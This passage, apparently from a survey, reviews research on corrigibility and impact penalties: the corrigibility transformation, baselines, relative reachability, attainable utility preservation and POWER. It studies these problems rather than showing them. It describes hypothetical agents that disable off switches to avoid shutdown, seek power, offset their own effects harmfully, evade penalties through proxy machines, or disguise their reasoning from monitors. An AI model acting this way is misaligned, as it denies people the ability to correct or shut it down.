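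A real agent would have to learn the five scores from data. Nayebi proves that the probability of a violation is then at most a constant times the total error. The error has to be small in every possible situation, whereas training and testing usually measure an average. In the example above, if the truthfulness score is off by just 0.01 in some situation, and no other error cancels this, the theorem can't guarantee a probability of violation below 40%. Wider gaps between the weights don't help, because they magnify the error too.

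The theorem for many rounds has stricter conditions. It requires the gaps to be larger than anything the agent could gain later, which is possible only if the discount factor γ is below 1/9. A reward two steps away then counts for less than 1.3% of its value, so the theorem doesn't cover agents that plan far ahead, such as the robot with the box and the vase, which had a γ of 0.9. The theorem also bounds how far people gradually lose control, on a scale from 0 to 1. Over 100 rounds without a violation, the bound on the probability that this loss passes 0.9 is e^(−0.81/200), or 99.6%, which is too weak to give much assurance.

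*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) gets an agent to accept correction without ranking objectives. Suppose a robot heading for a goal may be asked to shut down, and can press a button that blocks such requests. Hudson lets the robot ignore requests without penalty. The reward for each action is then the Q-value the action would have if the robot ignored requests, plus a small bonus if the robot obeys. Pressing the button only wastes time, so the robot does best by heading straight for the goal and shutting down if asked.

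Hudson proves that this works for nearly any goal and does not reduce performance before a request arrives, provided that an action has the same results whichever goal the agent has. The method worked in small grid worlds, and a version written into prompts made language models much less likely to disguise their reasoning from a monitor that could shut them down. But it does not change the original goal, so a robot whose goal does not include protecting the vase will still break it on the way unless someone stops the robot in time.

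## How can an agent be penalised for side effects that nobody listed?

An impact penalty subtracts from the agent's reward a general measure of how much the agent has changed the world. It is meant to discourage the agent from breaking the vase even if the designer never listed that as a harm.

An agent can be penalised for making large changes, on the assumption that most unplanned changes are unwelcome. Amodei and colleagues expect a random change to be very bad more often than very good, because people have arranged their homes and workplaces to suit themselves. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes such a penalty as a coarse approximation to the part of the reward that doesn't concern the task.

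### Reward minus change

Krakovna and colleagues give the agent this reward at each step:

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here sₜ₊₁ is the state after the agent's action, and s′ₜ₊₁ is the baseline, the state the designer compares it with. The deviation measure d gives the distance between the two, and β is the weight of the penalty. Most published proposals fit this form, so their designers have to choose a baseline, a deviation measure and a weight.

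In the examples that follow, d is the number of objects that are whole in one state and destroyed in the other. Researchers use subtler measures, mostly based on what the agent could still achieve from each state. But even this crude count protects both the mirror and the vase, whether or not the designer thought of them.

### Early proposals

In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) propose an impact penalty for very powerful systems. The system maximises u − μR, where u is its score on the task, R is its impact and μ is the weight on impact. The score has an upper limit but the impact has none, so a large enough impact always outweighs success at the task. The baseline for measuring impact is the world in which nobody ever turned the system on. To make that world a real possibility, they would send the starting signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny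 chance of blocking it. The system then compares its predictions for the case where the signal gets through with those for the case where it doesn't.

One proposal is to describe the world by millions or billions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. The hope is that no system could gain great power without disturbing some of them. Impact is measured by changes in the probabilities of these facts, because almost any action changes the actual course of events. In a very close election, giving one voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast might decide the winner. Nobody could have predicted that, so the breakfast barely changes the probabilities and counts as low impact.

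Getting useful work out of such a system is harder. The designers could start with a penalty weight so large that the system does nothing, and lower it gradually. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a single small reduction might take the system from idleness to dangerous behaviour, and that for some tasks no safe weight may exist. One of their alternatives splits a job between two systems. For a laser aimed at an approaching asteroid, one system computes the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical, and each calculates its own impact as if the other were switched off. Under that assumption the laser would miss, so each system's calculated impact is small, but the two coordinates together allow the laser to hit the asteroid.

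Another early proposal was a whitelist of permitted changes. *Worrying about the Vase*, a 2018 blog post by Alexander Turner (TurnTrout), describes an agent that divides what it sees into objects and estimates what each one is. A supervisor shows it examples of acceptable changes, and it is penalised for any others. In 100 random grid worlds with moderate sensor noise, the agent reached every goal without a side effect, while an ordinary learner broke more than 80 vases. If the whitelist omits an acceptable change, the agent misses an opportunity, whereas a gap in a list of prohibitions allows damage. But the agent is also penalised for unlisted changes that other people make, which gives it a reason to stop them, a fault Turner calls clinginess.

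### The starting state and the diner's sushi

The simplest baseline is the agent's starting state. Amodei and colleagues considered penalising distance from that state, but noted that the agent would then resist every change, including those caused by natural processes and other agents.

Krakovna and colleagues built a small test, a grid that represents a sushi restaurant. After each of the agent's actions, a conveyor belt carries a dish one square closer to a diner, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 for reaching a goal square, and can get there just as quickly whether or not it pushes the dish off the belt on the way. Compared with the starting state, d is 1 if the dish is eaten, because an object has been destroyed, and 0 if the dish is lying whole beside the belt, so the agent pushes it off to avoid the penalty.

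This is called interference. The agent stops an event it didn't cause, only because the penalty counts the event as a change. Not every deviation measure leads to interference. When the penalty depended only on whether the agent could return to the exact starting state, the agent had no reason to take the sushi, but only because it could not restore that state whatever it did and so always received the maximum penalty.

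### Inaction from the start and the rescued vase

To separate the agent's effects from other changes, the designer can compare the current state with the one that would exist if the agent had done nothing since the start. The diner would have eaten the sushi anyway, so its being eaten no longer counts as a deviation, and the agent has no reason to take the sushi away.

"Doing nothing" can mean that nobody deployed the agent, or that the agent chose the no-op at every step. The outcomes can differ, since a robot that stands still in a doorway blocks the door. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, distinguish the two by adding a separate set of transition probabilities to the MDP for a world without the agent. They call an agent's performance detrimental if it leaves people with less value, on average, than they would have in that world.

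Using inaction from the start as the baseline creates a new problem, which Krakovna and colleagues show with a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase will break if it reaches the end of the belt, and the agent gets a reward of 50 for taking it off. Because the vase breaks in the baseline, a rescued vase counts as a deviation for as long as it stays whole.

Suppose an episode lasts 20 steps, the vase would have broken at step 5, and the agent loses 1 point for each step with a deviation. If the agent leaves the rescued vase on the floor, it loses points for steps 5 to 20 and ends with 34 of its 50 points. If it puts the vase back on the belt at once, the vase breaks at step 8, and the agent loses points only for steps 5, 6 and 7 and ends with 47. It therefore rescues the vase, collects the reward and then lets the vase break.

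An agent is offsetting when it undoes the results of its own actions to return to the baseline. In a blog post, Turner imagines an agent that cures cancer and then kills an equal number of people to keep its overall impact low. Naiff and Goel (2023) add in *Low-impact agency* that reversing an old change can be especially harmful, because people may have made decisions that depend on it.

### Comparing one step at a time

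*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced a baseline called stepwise inaction, which removes the incentive to offset. At each step, the agent compares the result of its action with the result of doing nothing for that step, given everything it has already done. Once the vase is on the floor, doing nothing leaves it whole, so putting it back on the belt is a new deviation instead of a return to the baseline. The agent is penalised once for each change, when it makes the change, and never for doing nothing. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) still uses stepwise inaction for these reasons.

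Turner and colleagues interpret each baseline as an assumption about why the world suits people. The starting state is a good baseline if people arranged everything beforehand. Inaction from the start is a good one if processes already under way will keep things in order. Stepwise inaction allows for people who keep responding to what the agent does.

However, a comparison over one step misses delayed effects. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later. When it hits the ground, it would break whether or not the agent acted on that step, so the agent is never penalised for breaking it.

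The same gap can appear with an off switch. In an example from Turner and colleagues, an agent is shut down unless it disables the switch within two steps, and the penalty is based on how long the agent could keep running. Disabling the switch at the first step barely changes this compared with waiting, because the agent could still disable it at the second. With a discount factor of 0.996, the penalty is only 1, but it would be 250 if disabling the switch were compared with actually being shut down.

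The usual remedy is to simulate two futures, one that begins with the agent's action and one that begins with a no-op. In both, the agent does nothing afterwards. Turner and colleagues compare the two futures at a single later time, which misses anything that happens after it. Krakovna and colleagues average over all later times instead. For a single vase, their formula comes to

(1 − γ)(d₀ + γd₁ + γ²d₂ + …)

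where dₖ is the deviation k steps into the simulation. If the vase hits the ground three steps in, d is 0 for k = 0, 1 and 2, and 1 from then on, so the sum is γ³. With γ = 0.9, the agent pays 0.729 as soon as it lets go.

### The open door and the wind

Simulated futures do not reveal every side effect. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that must open the front door of a house to go to a shop. If the door stays open, the wind knocks over a vase inside.

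With stepwise inaction, the agent is penalised when it opens the door, because in the simulation it does nothing afterwards and the vase breaks. Ignoring discounting, this penalty is 1. Once the door is open, the vase breaks by default, so walking away adds no penalty. Closing the door would save the vase, but an intact vase is now a deviation from the default, which adds another penalty of 1 if the measure counts all changes. If the measure counts only losses, closing the door adds no penalty but takes an extra step. In both cases, the agent does better by leaving the door open.

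With inaction from the start, the vase is whole in the baseline, so the agent pays for a broken vase and has a reason to close the door. Each baseline therefore gives the wrong result in one of the three cases:

| Baseline | The sushi | The rescued vase | The open door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | takes it off the belt | keeps it safe | closes it |
| Inaction from the start | leaves it alone | puts it back on the belt | closes it |
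| Stepwise inaction with simulated futures | leaves it alone | keeps it safe | leaves it open |

Krakovna's blog post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020) gives a more serious example of the door problem. A car has to accelerate to reach its destination, but if it then does nothing, it will run a red light and hit a pedestrian. The car is penalised for the predicted collision when it accelerates, whether or not it later stops at the light, so once it is moving, the penalty gives it no reason to brake.

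Part of the problem is that the simulated agent can never act again. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent about to jump would be penalised for a bad landing, because the simulation doesn't let it prepare to land. They suggest simulating what the agent would actually do next. An agent would then not be penalised for opening a door it planned to close.

### Which effects should the agent undo?

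Closing the door is a form of offsetting, since the agent reverses its own earlier action. Krakovna and her co-authors conclude that offsetting is sometimes desirable, depending on what the agent undoes. The purpose of the task is to keep the vase safe, so the agent should not undo the rescue. The open door is only a means of getting to the shop, so the agent should close it. A penalty measured against inaction from the start encourages both kinds of offsetting, while one measured against stepwise inaction encourages neither.

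They prefer to use inaction from the start as the baseline and let the task reward protect the results of the task. The designer could give a reward of 2 for every step on which the vase is whole, instead of 50 at the moment of rescue. With a penalty of 1 per step, the agent then gains 1 per step by keeping the vase safe. Krakovna argues that designers can reasonably be expected to state what the task should achieve, but not to list everything an agent should not do.

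Lindner and colleagues have three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent accept other side effects of the finished task. Some tasks have no finished state, and the agent earns rewards along the way. An agent that keeps earning rewards after finishing a task has a reason to avoid being shut down.

Another option for tasks with occasional rewards, described in Krakovna's blog post, is to restart the baseline whenever the agent earns one. After the rescue, the baseline begins with the vase on the floor, so breaking it counts as a deviation. On the way to the shop, the agent earns nothing until it arrives, so the baseline still begins with the house closed and the agent should shut the door. Lindner and colleagues would instead use a causal model to identify the consequences of reaching the goal, then stop the agent from undoing those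 while letting it undo other effects. They leave open how to do this for tasks without a clear goal state.

### A formal definition of interference

The 2020 paper also makes interference precise. Its agent receives an additional reward for being able to complete an unknown future task, instead of a penalty for change. To isolate the effect of this extra reward, the definition sets the task reward to zero. Let W(π) be the total discounted extra reward that the agent can expect from the start under policy π, and let π′ be the baseline policy, such as always doing nothing. There is an interference incentive if some policy π has

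W(π) > W(π′)

In other words, an agent with no task should have no reason to depart from the default.

A simplified sushi restaurant shows how the incentive arises. The dish is either available or eaten. If the agent does nothing, the diner eats it after one step, but the agent can also hold it back indefinitely. The future task is equally likely to require either state, and the extra reward at each step is (1 − γ) times the average of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps the future task would take. With γ = 0.9, this is 0.1 × (1 + 0.9)/2 = 0.095 while the dish is available. Once the dish is eaten, a task that needs it is impossible, and the extra reward falls to 0.1 × (0 + 1)/2 = 0.05. The agent has an interference incentive because holding the dish back earns a discounted total of 10 × 0.095 = 0.95, while doing nothing earns 0.095 + 9 × 0.05 = 0.545.

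To remove this incentive, Krakovna and colleagues imagine a second agent that has followed the baseline policy from the start. The real agent gets credit for a future task only once both agents could have completed it, so N becomes the larger of their completion times. In the restaurant, the second agent no longer has the dish after the first step, so the real agent gains nothing by keeping it. Holding the dish back now earns 0.095 + 9 × 0.045 = 0.5, which is less than the 0.545 for doing nothing.

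This provably works in every deterministic environment, where each action has a single possible result. The longer of the two completion times is at least as long as the second agent's, so no policy can earn more extra reward than the baseline policy. The proof covers only the incentive that the extra reward creates. If the task itself rewarded the agent for getting sushi, the agent could still take the diner's dish.

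Chance makes the comparison harder. Suppose a visitor enters a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should not interfere in those cases, and should not break the vase itself in the other 90%. Comparing only the probability of a broken vase would not ensure this, because an agent could keep visitors out and break the vase itself 10% of the time. Krakovna and colleagues would therefore compare what happens with what would have happened under the same chance events. A simulator can replay the same random numbers, but they do not know how to make this comparison outside a simulator.

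### When doing nothing is dangerous

Inaction is a poor baseline for a car on a winding road, where doing nothing soon leads to a crash. Krakovna and colleagues note that a stepwise inaction baseline would not penalise the car for spilling coffee on its seats, because the coffee would also spill in the crash. Inaction from the start has the same defect if the agent takes over from a human driver while the car is moving. Inaction is a reasonable baseline for a cleaning robot, which can usually stop without hurting anyone, though even a household robot can do damage by stopping suddenly, for example while carrying a heavy box.

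Amodei and colleagues suggested replacing inaction with a policy that is known to be safe, even if it does the task badly. For the car, this could mean staying in its lane at a moderate speed. But a robot carrying a box would need a different policy, so a designer needs expert knowledge of each task, and the penalty becomes less general. In a comment on Krakovna's post, Turner suggests training a simpler policy to represent what normally happens and using it as the stepwise baseline.

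More recent work also requires someone to supply the default. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalises harm much as Richens and colleagues do, relative to a reference action that the designer specifies in advance or takes from a baseline policy. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) covers insurance against AI agents' side effects on systems such as financial ledgers and databases. A contract fixes the no-op for each situation in advance, so that an agent's operator can't choose the default that makes the agent's effects look smallest after seeing the price.

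## How is the size of a side effect measured?

After choosing a baseline, designers need a deviation measure, a formula for how far the actual state is from that baseline. They could count destroyed objects, but a teacup would then count as much as a piano, and they would have to define what an object is and when it is destroyed.

Measuring side effects by a physical quantity avoids those decisions but can produce absurd rankings. Naiff and Goel discuss an AI system whose actions push the Earth slightly off balance, which will shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Killing everyone on Earth would displace far less mass, so a measure based on displaced mass would treat it as trivial by comparison. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose controller is rewarded for production and penalised for the mass of its waste. Suppose one reaction releases 1 kilogram of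 poison, while an equally productive one releases 5 kilograms of oxygen. The controller will choose the poison unless the penalty is weighted so heavily that it shuts the plant down.

The main proposals instead measure what a change makes possible or impossible for the agent. Breaking a vase then counts as a large change because the agent can no longer do anything that needs the vase, such as putting flowers in it.

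### Can the agent get back?

The simplest of these measures asks how hard it would be for the agent to return to the baseline. In their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of a state y from a state x as

R(x; y) = max over π of E[ γᵣᴺ ]

Here N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y, and γᵣ is a discount factor. If γᵣ is 0.9 and the robot needs three steps, the reachability is 0.729. If it can never reach y, the reachability is 0. When γᵣ is 1, the number of steps doesn't matter, and R is the agent's highest achievable probability of ever reaching y.

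The unreachability of the baseline state s′ from the actual state s is

d_UR(s; s′) = 1 − R(s; s′)

With γᵣ = 1, the agent is penalized only for changes it may be unable to reverse. With a smaller γᵣ, it is also penalized slightly for reversible changes, because undoing them takes time.

Unreachability can't exceed 1, and a single irreversible change is enough to bring it there. An agent that has to make an omelette therefore gets the full penalty of 1 when it breaks the first egg. It could then set the kitchen on fire without increasing its penalty, as Krakovna and colleagues point out in their 2020 paper.

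Even a harmless change can be irreversible in this strict sense. In one grid task, a box blocks the agent's way to its goal. The agent can push the box to the right, where it stays movable, or take a shorter route and push it into a corner, where it is stuck for good. Neither route lets the agent restore the exact starting state, because pushing the box right and then back leaves the agent on the other side of it. Both routes get a penalty of 1, so the agent takes the shorter one and leaves the box in the corner.

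### Counting the states that are lost

Relative reachability looks at every state instead of only the baseline state:

d_RR(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(0, R(s′; x) − R(s; x))

The sum runs over all states x, and |S| is the number of states. For each x, the formula measures how much harder x is to reach than it would have been from the baseline. A state that is easier to reach contributes 0.

Suppose a robot can stand in any of three positions in a room with two vases, each of which is either whole or broken. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 states. The robot can walk freely between the positions and can break a vase at any time, but can't repair one. With γᵣ = 1 and both vases whole in the baseline, the two measures give these results:

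| Vases broken | States the robot can still reach | Relative reachability | Unreachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 6 | 6/12 = 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 3 | 9/12 = 0.75 | 1 |

Once the robot breaks one vase, it can no longer reach the six states in which that vase is whole. Breaking the other vase puts three more states out of reach. Unreachability is 1 whether one or both vases are broken, so only relative reachability gives the robot a reason to spare the second vase.

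The formula also depends on which states the agent can reach, not just how many. Krakovna and colleagues give an example with two vases in which a state records only whether each vase is broken, so there are four states. Suppose vase 2 is broken in the baseline, but the agent has broken vase 1 instead. The agent can reach two states either way, but one of the four states can be reached from the baseline and not from the agent's current state, so the measure is 1/4. They contrast this with empowerment, which measures how reliably an agent can bring about many different outcomes. An agent that replaced a diner's sushi with a vase might have as much empowerment as before, so a penalty for lost empowerment could fail to count the loss of the sushi.

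### The falling price of a vase

In the table, breaking the first vase adds 0.5 to relative reachability, and breaking the second adds only 0.25. Krakovna and colleagues do not pursue this pattern, but it follows from their formula. With m robot positions and n vases, there are m × 2ⁿ states. Once k vases are broken, the robot can reach m × 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ of them. Relative reachability is therefore 1 − 1/2ᵏ, and breaking the k-th vase adds 1/2ᵏ. Breaking the tenth vase adds less than 0.001, no matter how many vases are in the room.

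This matters when a robot has several vases in its way. Suppose the penalty has a weight of 10 and applies once per vase, when the robot breaks it, and that walking around a vase reduces the reward by 1. The penalty for breaking the first vase is 5, so a robot with only one vase in its way walks around it. But the total penalty for breaking ten vases is 10 × (1 − 1/2¹⁰), or about 9.99, while ten detours reduce the reward by 10. A robot that plans ahead and discounts future rewards only slightly will break all ten. Relative reachability therefore has a milder form of the fault it was meant to correct, since the total penalty still has a ceiling and most of it falls on the first few vases.

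This happens because every state has the same weight. A state describes all the vases at once, so breaking the first vase puts half of all states out of reach, including half of those in which the second is whole. People care about some states much more than others, so Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving states different weights, which an agent could learn from human feedback. A designer could also set a separate goal for keeping each vase whole. With ten vases, each breakage would then add 1/10 to the penalty. But the designer would have to list the vases, which a general penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

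Relative reachability also takes a lot of computation, because it compares all pairs of states. Twenty objects that can each be whole or broken have over a million possible states and over a trillion pairs. Krakovna and colleagues accept that the exact measure is impractical beyond small grid worlds, and suggest using a representative set of states instead.

In a large environment, an agent may also be unable to reach exactly the same state twice. One version of the measure therefore gives partial credit of e^(−δ) for reaching a state at distance δ from the intended one. If a robot could replace a broken vase with a similar one at a distance of 0.1, it would get about 90% of the full credit. Someone has to choose the distances, though, and the owner of an heirloom vase may not agree that a copy is only 0.1 away from the original.

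### How well could the agent pursue other goals?

In attainable utility preservation (AUP), the designer supplies a set of auxiliary rewards, one for each of the other goals, and the agent learns a Q-value for each. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues define the penalty for taking action a in state s as

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

where ∅ is the no-op, the action of doing nothing for one step. The agent then maximises its task reward minus λ times this penalty.

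The auxiliary rewards don't have to resemble anything that people want. Turner and colleagues argue that an agent's abilities to pursue different goals are linked. Paint spilled in a factory gets in the way of every goal that needs a clean floor, and a broken machine delays everything made on it. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals will therefore often preserve its ability to pursue the right one, even if the right one isn't among them.

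Suppose there are two auxiliary rewards, and doing nothing gives Q-values of 0.8 and 0.4. The agent could break something, which makes the first reward harder to earn, or gain control of something useful, which makes both easier to earn. The table uses the simple average of the changes in Q-value, as in the version of AUP in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022).

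| Action | Q-values | Average of all changes | Average of losses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.8 and 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Break something | 0.3 and 0.4 | (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gain control | 0.95 and 0.9 | (0.15 + 0.5)/2 = 0.325 | 0 |

AUP penalises gaining control more than breaking something, although the agent that gains control has lost nothing.

The original formula divides the sum of the changes by the sum of the Q-values for doing nothing, here 1.2. The penalties are then about 0.42 for breaking something and 0.54 for gaining control. An action that reduced every Q-value to 0 would have a penalty of 1, which makes λ easier to interpret. In Turner and colleagues' grid tasks, reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and ended the episode, after which the agent could not earn any auxiliary reward. Reaching the goal was therefore worth 1 − λ, and the agent would not do it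 if λ was above 1.

Because of the division, the designer can also multiply all the auxiliary rewards by 100 without changing the penalty. But adding a constant does change it. Suppose the designer adds 1 to both auxiliary rewards at every step, which has no effect on the best way to pursue either goal. With a discount factor of 0.9, each Q-value rises by 10. The changes in Q-value stay the same, but the divisor grows from 1.2 to 21.2, so the penalty for breaking something falls from 0.42 to 0.02. Turner and colleagues prove that with a different divisor, the penalty for some mild reference action, neither multiplying the rewards nor adding a constant affects the result.

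Relative reachability and AUP are two cases of one general formula, which Krakovna and colleagues call a value-difference measure:

d(s; s′) = Σₓ wₓ f(Vₓ(s′) − Vₓ(s))

Vₓ(s) measures how well the agent can do from state s by standard x, wₓ is the weight of that standard, and f converts a difference into a penalty. In relative reachability, the standards are states to reach, and f(z) = max(0, z) penalizes only losses. In AUP, the standards are auxiliary rewards, and f(z) = |z| penalizes gains too. Designers can combine either f with either set of standards.

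### Should gains count as side effects?

Turner's early blog post *Towards a New Impact Measure* argues that large effects come in two forms. In the first, an agent commits so many resources to its goal that few remain for anything else. Painting some cars pink has little impact, but filling the universe with pink cars leaves almost nothing for other goals. In the second, the agent gains power by improving its ability to achieve nearly any goal, for example by developing a powerful general-purpose algorithm. A penalty on losses, such as ordinary damage, covers only the first form, which is a reason to also penalise an agent for becoming more capable.

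The second form matters when an agent can disable its off switch. Suppose that doing nothing leads to shutdown, which makes both auxiliary Q-values 0, and that disabling the switch keeps them at 0.8 and 0.4. Disabling the switch lowers neither value, so a penalty on losses alone is 0, while a penalty that averages all changes is 0.6. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues argue that the agent must remain able to pursue a corrected goal and that people must also remain able to make the correction.

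A penalty on all changes also discourages improvements. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that discovers a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air while working on another task. People would want the agent to use it, but an impact penalty discourages doing so. Krakovna and colleagues also warn that penalising gains can hinder desirable change more than penalising losses does. For a delivery robot, repairing a broken lift and taking the keys to every flat might raise the same Q-values by the same amounts, and AUP would then penalise both equally.

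A limit on gains is also easier to evade than a limit on losses. The Q-values describe what the agent itself can do, so an agent could build a second machine that it doesn't control and let it acquire power instead. Naiff and Goel report that this can get around a penalty on gains but not a penalty on losses, because the agent is still penalized for losing its own abilities.

### A reward for being ready

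The future-task reward that Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2020 rests on the idea that a side effect matters because people may want the agent to do something else in the same place afterwards. In state s, this extra reward is

r_aux(s) = β · D(s) · Σᵢ F(i) Vᵢ(s), where Vᵢ(s) = E[ γ^(Nᵢ) ]

F(i) is the probability that the next task is i, Nᵢ is the number of steps the agent would need to complete it from s, and β is the weight of future tasks relative to the current one. D(s) is 1 if the current task ends in s and 1 − γ otherwise. This treats γ as the probability that the current task continues for another step. If γ is 0.99, there is a 1% chance at each step that the agent has to start a new task.

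The designer now has to specify the possible future tasks instead of defining a side effect. Krakovna and colleagues make the simplest choice, in which each task is to reach one particular state and every state is equally likely to be the goal. They expect this to cover more complicated tasks too, because an agent that has left each of two vases intact can also do a task that needs both. If the only possible future task were to return to the starting state, the agent would in effect be rewarded for reversibility, and the agent with the omelette would again have no reason to avoid damaging the kitchen.

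In a deterministic environment, the future-task reward gives the same incentives as relative reachability if the agent gets credit for a task only once a second agent, which followed the baseline, could also have completed it. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a task would take three steps from the baseline but five from the actual state. The future-task reward for this task is 0.9⁵, or 0.590, and the relative reachability penalty is 0.9³ − 0.9⁵, or 0.139. They add up to 0.9³, or 0.729, which the agent can't change because it depends only on the baseline. Maximising the reward is therefore the same as minimising the penalty.

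If the agent could do the task in two steps, the reward would be 0.729 and the penalty 0, the same values as if it needed three. Gains therefore don't count under either method. Because every state is equally likely to be the next goal, the penalty for breaking the tenth vase is as small under the future-task reward as under relative reachability.

### Whose options count?

All these measures track what the agent can do, which may differ from what people can do. If a robot picks up the only key to a workshop and keeps it, the robot can still do everything it could before, but everyone else is locked out. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) criticizes both AUP and the future-task reward for this, and uses a veto similar to a shield to protect others from harm by the agent.

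Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, measure the effect on others directly. Their agent has a set of value functions V, each describing how well others might do from a given state, and a probability P(V) for each. When the agent finishes in state s′, it gets an extra reward proportional to

Σ P(V) · V(s′)

This rewards the agent for helping people as well as for not harming them. To count only losses compared with the starting state s₀, the designer replaces V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and V(s₀).

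Suppose one of two people, each equally likely, will use a workshop after the robot. By rearranging the tools, the robot raises the workshop's value from 10 to 12 for one of them and lowers it from 6 to 3 for the other. The average falls from 8 to 7.5. If only losses count, the first person's value is counted as 10 and the average falls to 6.5. A third version of the reward uses only the worst case, which falls from 6 to 3.

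The agent receives the extra reward when it finishes, which can give it a reason not to finish. If others can expect only negative returns afterwards, the agent can postpone its share of them by continuing its task. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that the best policy always finishes if there is no discounting, every step of the task gives the agent a negative reward, and finishing is possible. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024) returns to their approach and still lists the incentive to delay as a complication. The larger difficulty is that someone has to supply value functions that describe what other people want.

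### Why should lost options stand for harm?

A measure of lost options can miss harmful effects and count harmless ones. If a robot wakes the baby every night, the baby goes back to sleep and every state remains reachable, so with γᵣ = 1 relative reachability is zero. If the robot burns the household rubbish, it can never return to a state in which the rubbish exists. Lindner and colleagues conclude that designers still have to specify which effects are good or bad. AUP lets them do this by choosing auxiliary rewards, but these can be wrong or incomplete like any other reward.

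Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli justify protecting options without assuming that each lost option is harmful. They treat the designer's reward as a guess that someone will correct later. In their delayed-specification game, a person knows the true reward function, while the agent knows only a probability distribution over the possibilities. The person reveals the true reward at a random time, and the agent then pursues it as well as possible. Until then, the agent can't learn anything more about it. They compare the agent to a driver who waits where it will be easy to pick up whichever customer calls next.

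The agent's problem is how to act before it knows the true reward. Let R̄(s) be the average of the possible rewards in state s, and V̄(s) the average return the agent could earn from s if it learned the true reward there and acted perfectly afterwards. The first main theorem is that the expected return splits into two parts. One is the average reward R̄ that the agent collects before the correction, and the other is its ability, at the moment of correction, to pursue whichever goal turns out to be the right one. They call this ability POWER, and define it as

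POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · (V̄(s) − R̄(s))

Subtracting R̄(s) leaves out the reward for the current step, which the agent can no longer affect.

Suppose a robot is in a hall between a kitchen and a study, and each door locks permanently once the robot goes through it. The true goal is to be in one particular room, which is equally likely to be either, and the robot gets a reward of 1 for every step it spends there. With γ = 0.9, a robot that learns the goal while in the hall can go directly to the right room and get a total discounted reward of 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 9. A robot that is already locked in a room gets 10 if it is the right one and 0 otherwise, so V̄ is 5. POWER is 1 in the hall and 0.5 in either room.

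The second theorem applies when the person has the same probability p of revealing the goal at every step, which makes the average wait 1/p steps. Planning under this kind of uncertainty is extremely hard in general, but in this case the problem reduces to an ordinary MDP. The best policy until the correction maximises the reward

R̄(s) − (p/(1 − p)) · (V̄(baseline) − V̄(s))

with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. The formula looks much like task reward minus an impact penalty, and the weight now has a definite meaning. In *Conservative Agency*, λ only loosely expressed how wrong the designer thought the reward might be.

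| Chance of correction per step | Average wait | Weight p/(1 − p) | Room: R̄ + weight × V̄ | Hall: R̄ + weight × V̄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.01 | 100 steps | about 0.01 | 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 | 0 + 0.09 = 0.09 |
| p = 0.5 | 2 steps | 1 | 0.5 + 5 = 5.5 | 0 + 9 = 9 |

The table leaves out the baseline term, which is the same for both choices. The robot should pick a room at random and collect an average of 0.5 per step if the correction is probably far off, but wait in the hall if it is probably coming soon. The two choices are equally good when p is 1/9. An agent that will never be corrected should maximise R̄.

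The future-task approach is roughly the special case in which the true goal is equally likely to be any single state. The game explains why an agent should avoid breaking a vase when nobody has told it whether vases matter: breaking the vase makes every goal that requires it impossible, and one of those may be the true goal. This justification depends on the probability distribution over goals, which Turner and colleagues acknowledge is also hard to specify. If no goal on the robot's list involves the baby's sleep, neither R̄ nor V̄ gives the robot a reason to be quiet.

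### More options also mean more power

The game's formula rewards a gain in V̄ as much as it penalises an equal loss. Suppose the two auxiliary goals in the AUP example were the two possible true goals, and treat their Q-values as the values of the resulting states. The average value is then 0.6 after doing nothing, 0.35 after breaking something, and 0.925 after gaining control. Before weighting, the agent loses 0.25 for breaking something, as under AUP, but it earns 0.325 for gaining control, whereas AUP would subtract 0.325.

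Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), covers both sides of this tension. It presents AUP as a way to build agents that don't seek power on their own, and includes the game and theorems showing that most reward functions favour keeping options open. An agent ready for almost any goal needs resources and freedom of movement, which would also help it resist people.

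Turner and colleagues warn in the 2022 paper that it may be unwise to let an agent maximise its own POWER in an environment it shares with people. The agent might stop people from correcting it so that it could keep pursuing its present goal, or it might move too far away for them to reach easily. The game leaves out both dangers because the person always reveals the true reward at a time that doesn't depend on the agent's actions. An agent in the game therefore gains nothing by disabling an off switch to prevent a correction, but a real agent might.

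A penalty on losses alone falls between the two. Like the game, it treats breaking things as bad, but it neither rewards nor penalises gaining control. It also gives the agent no reason to leave the off switch alone. Turner and colleagues do not derive AUP or any other existing penalty from the game, and they describe choosing a baseline and deciding whether to count gains as "more of an art than a science".

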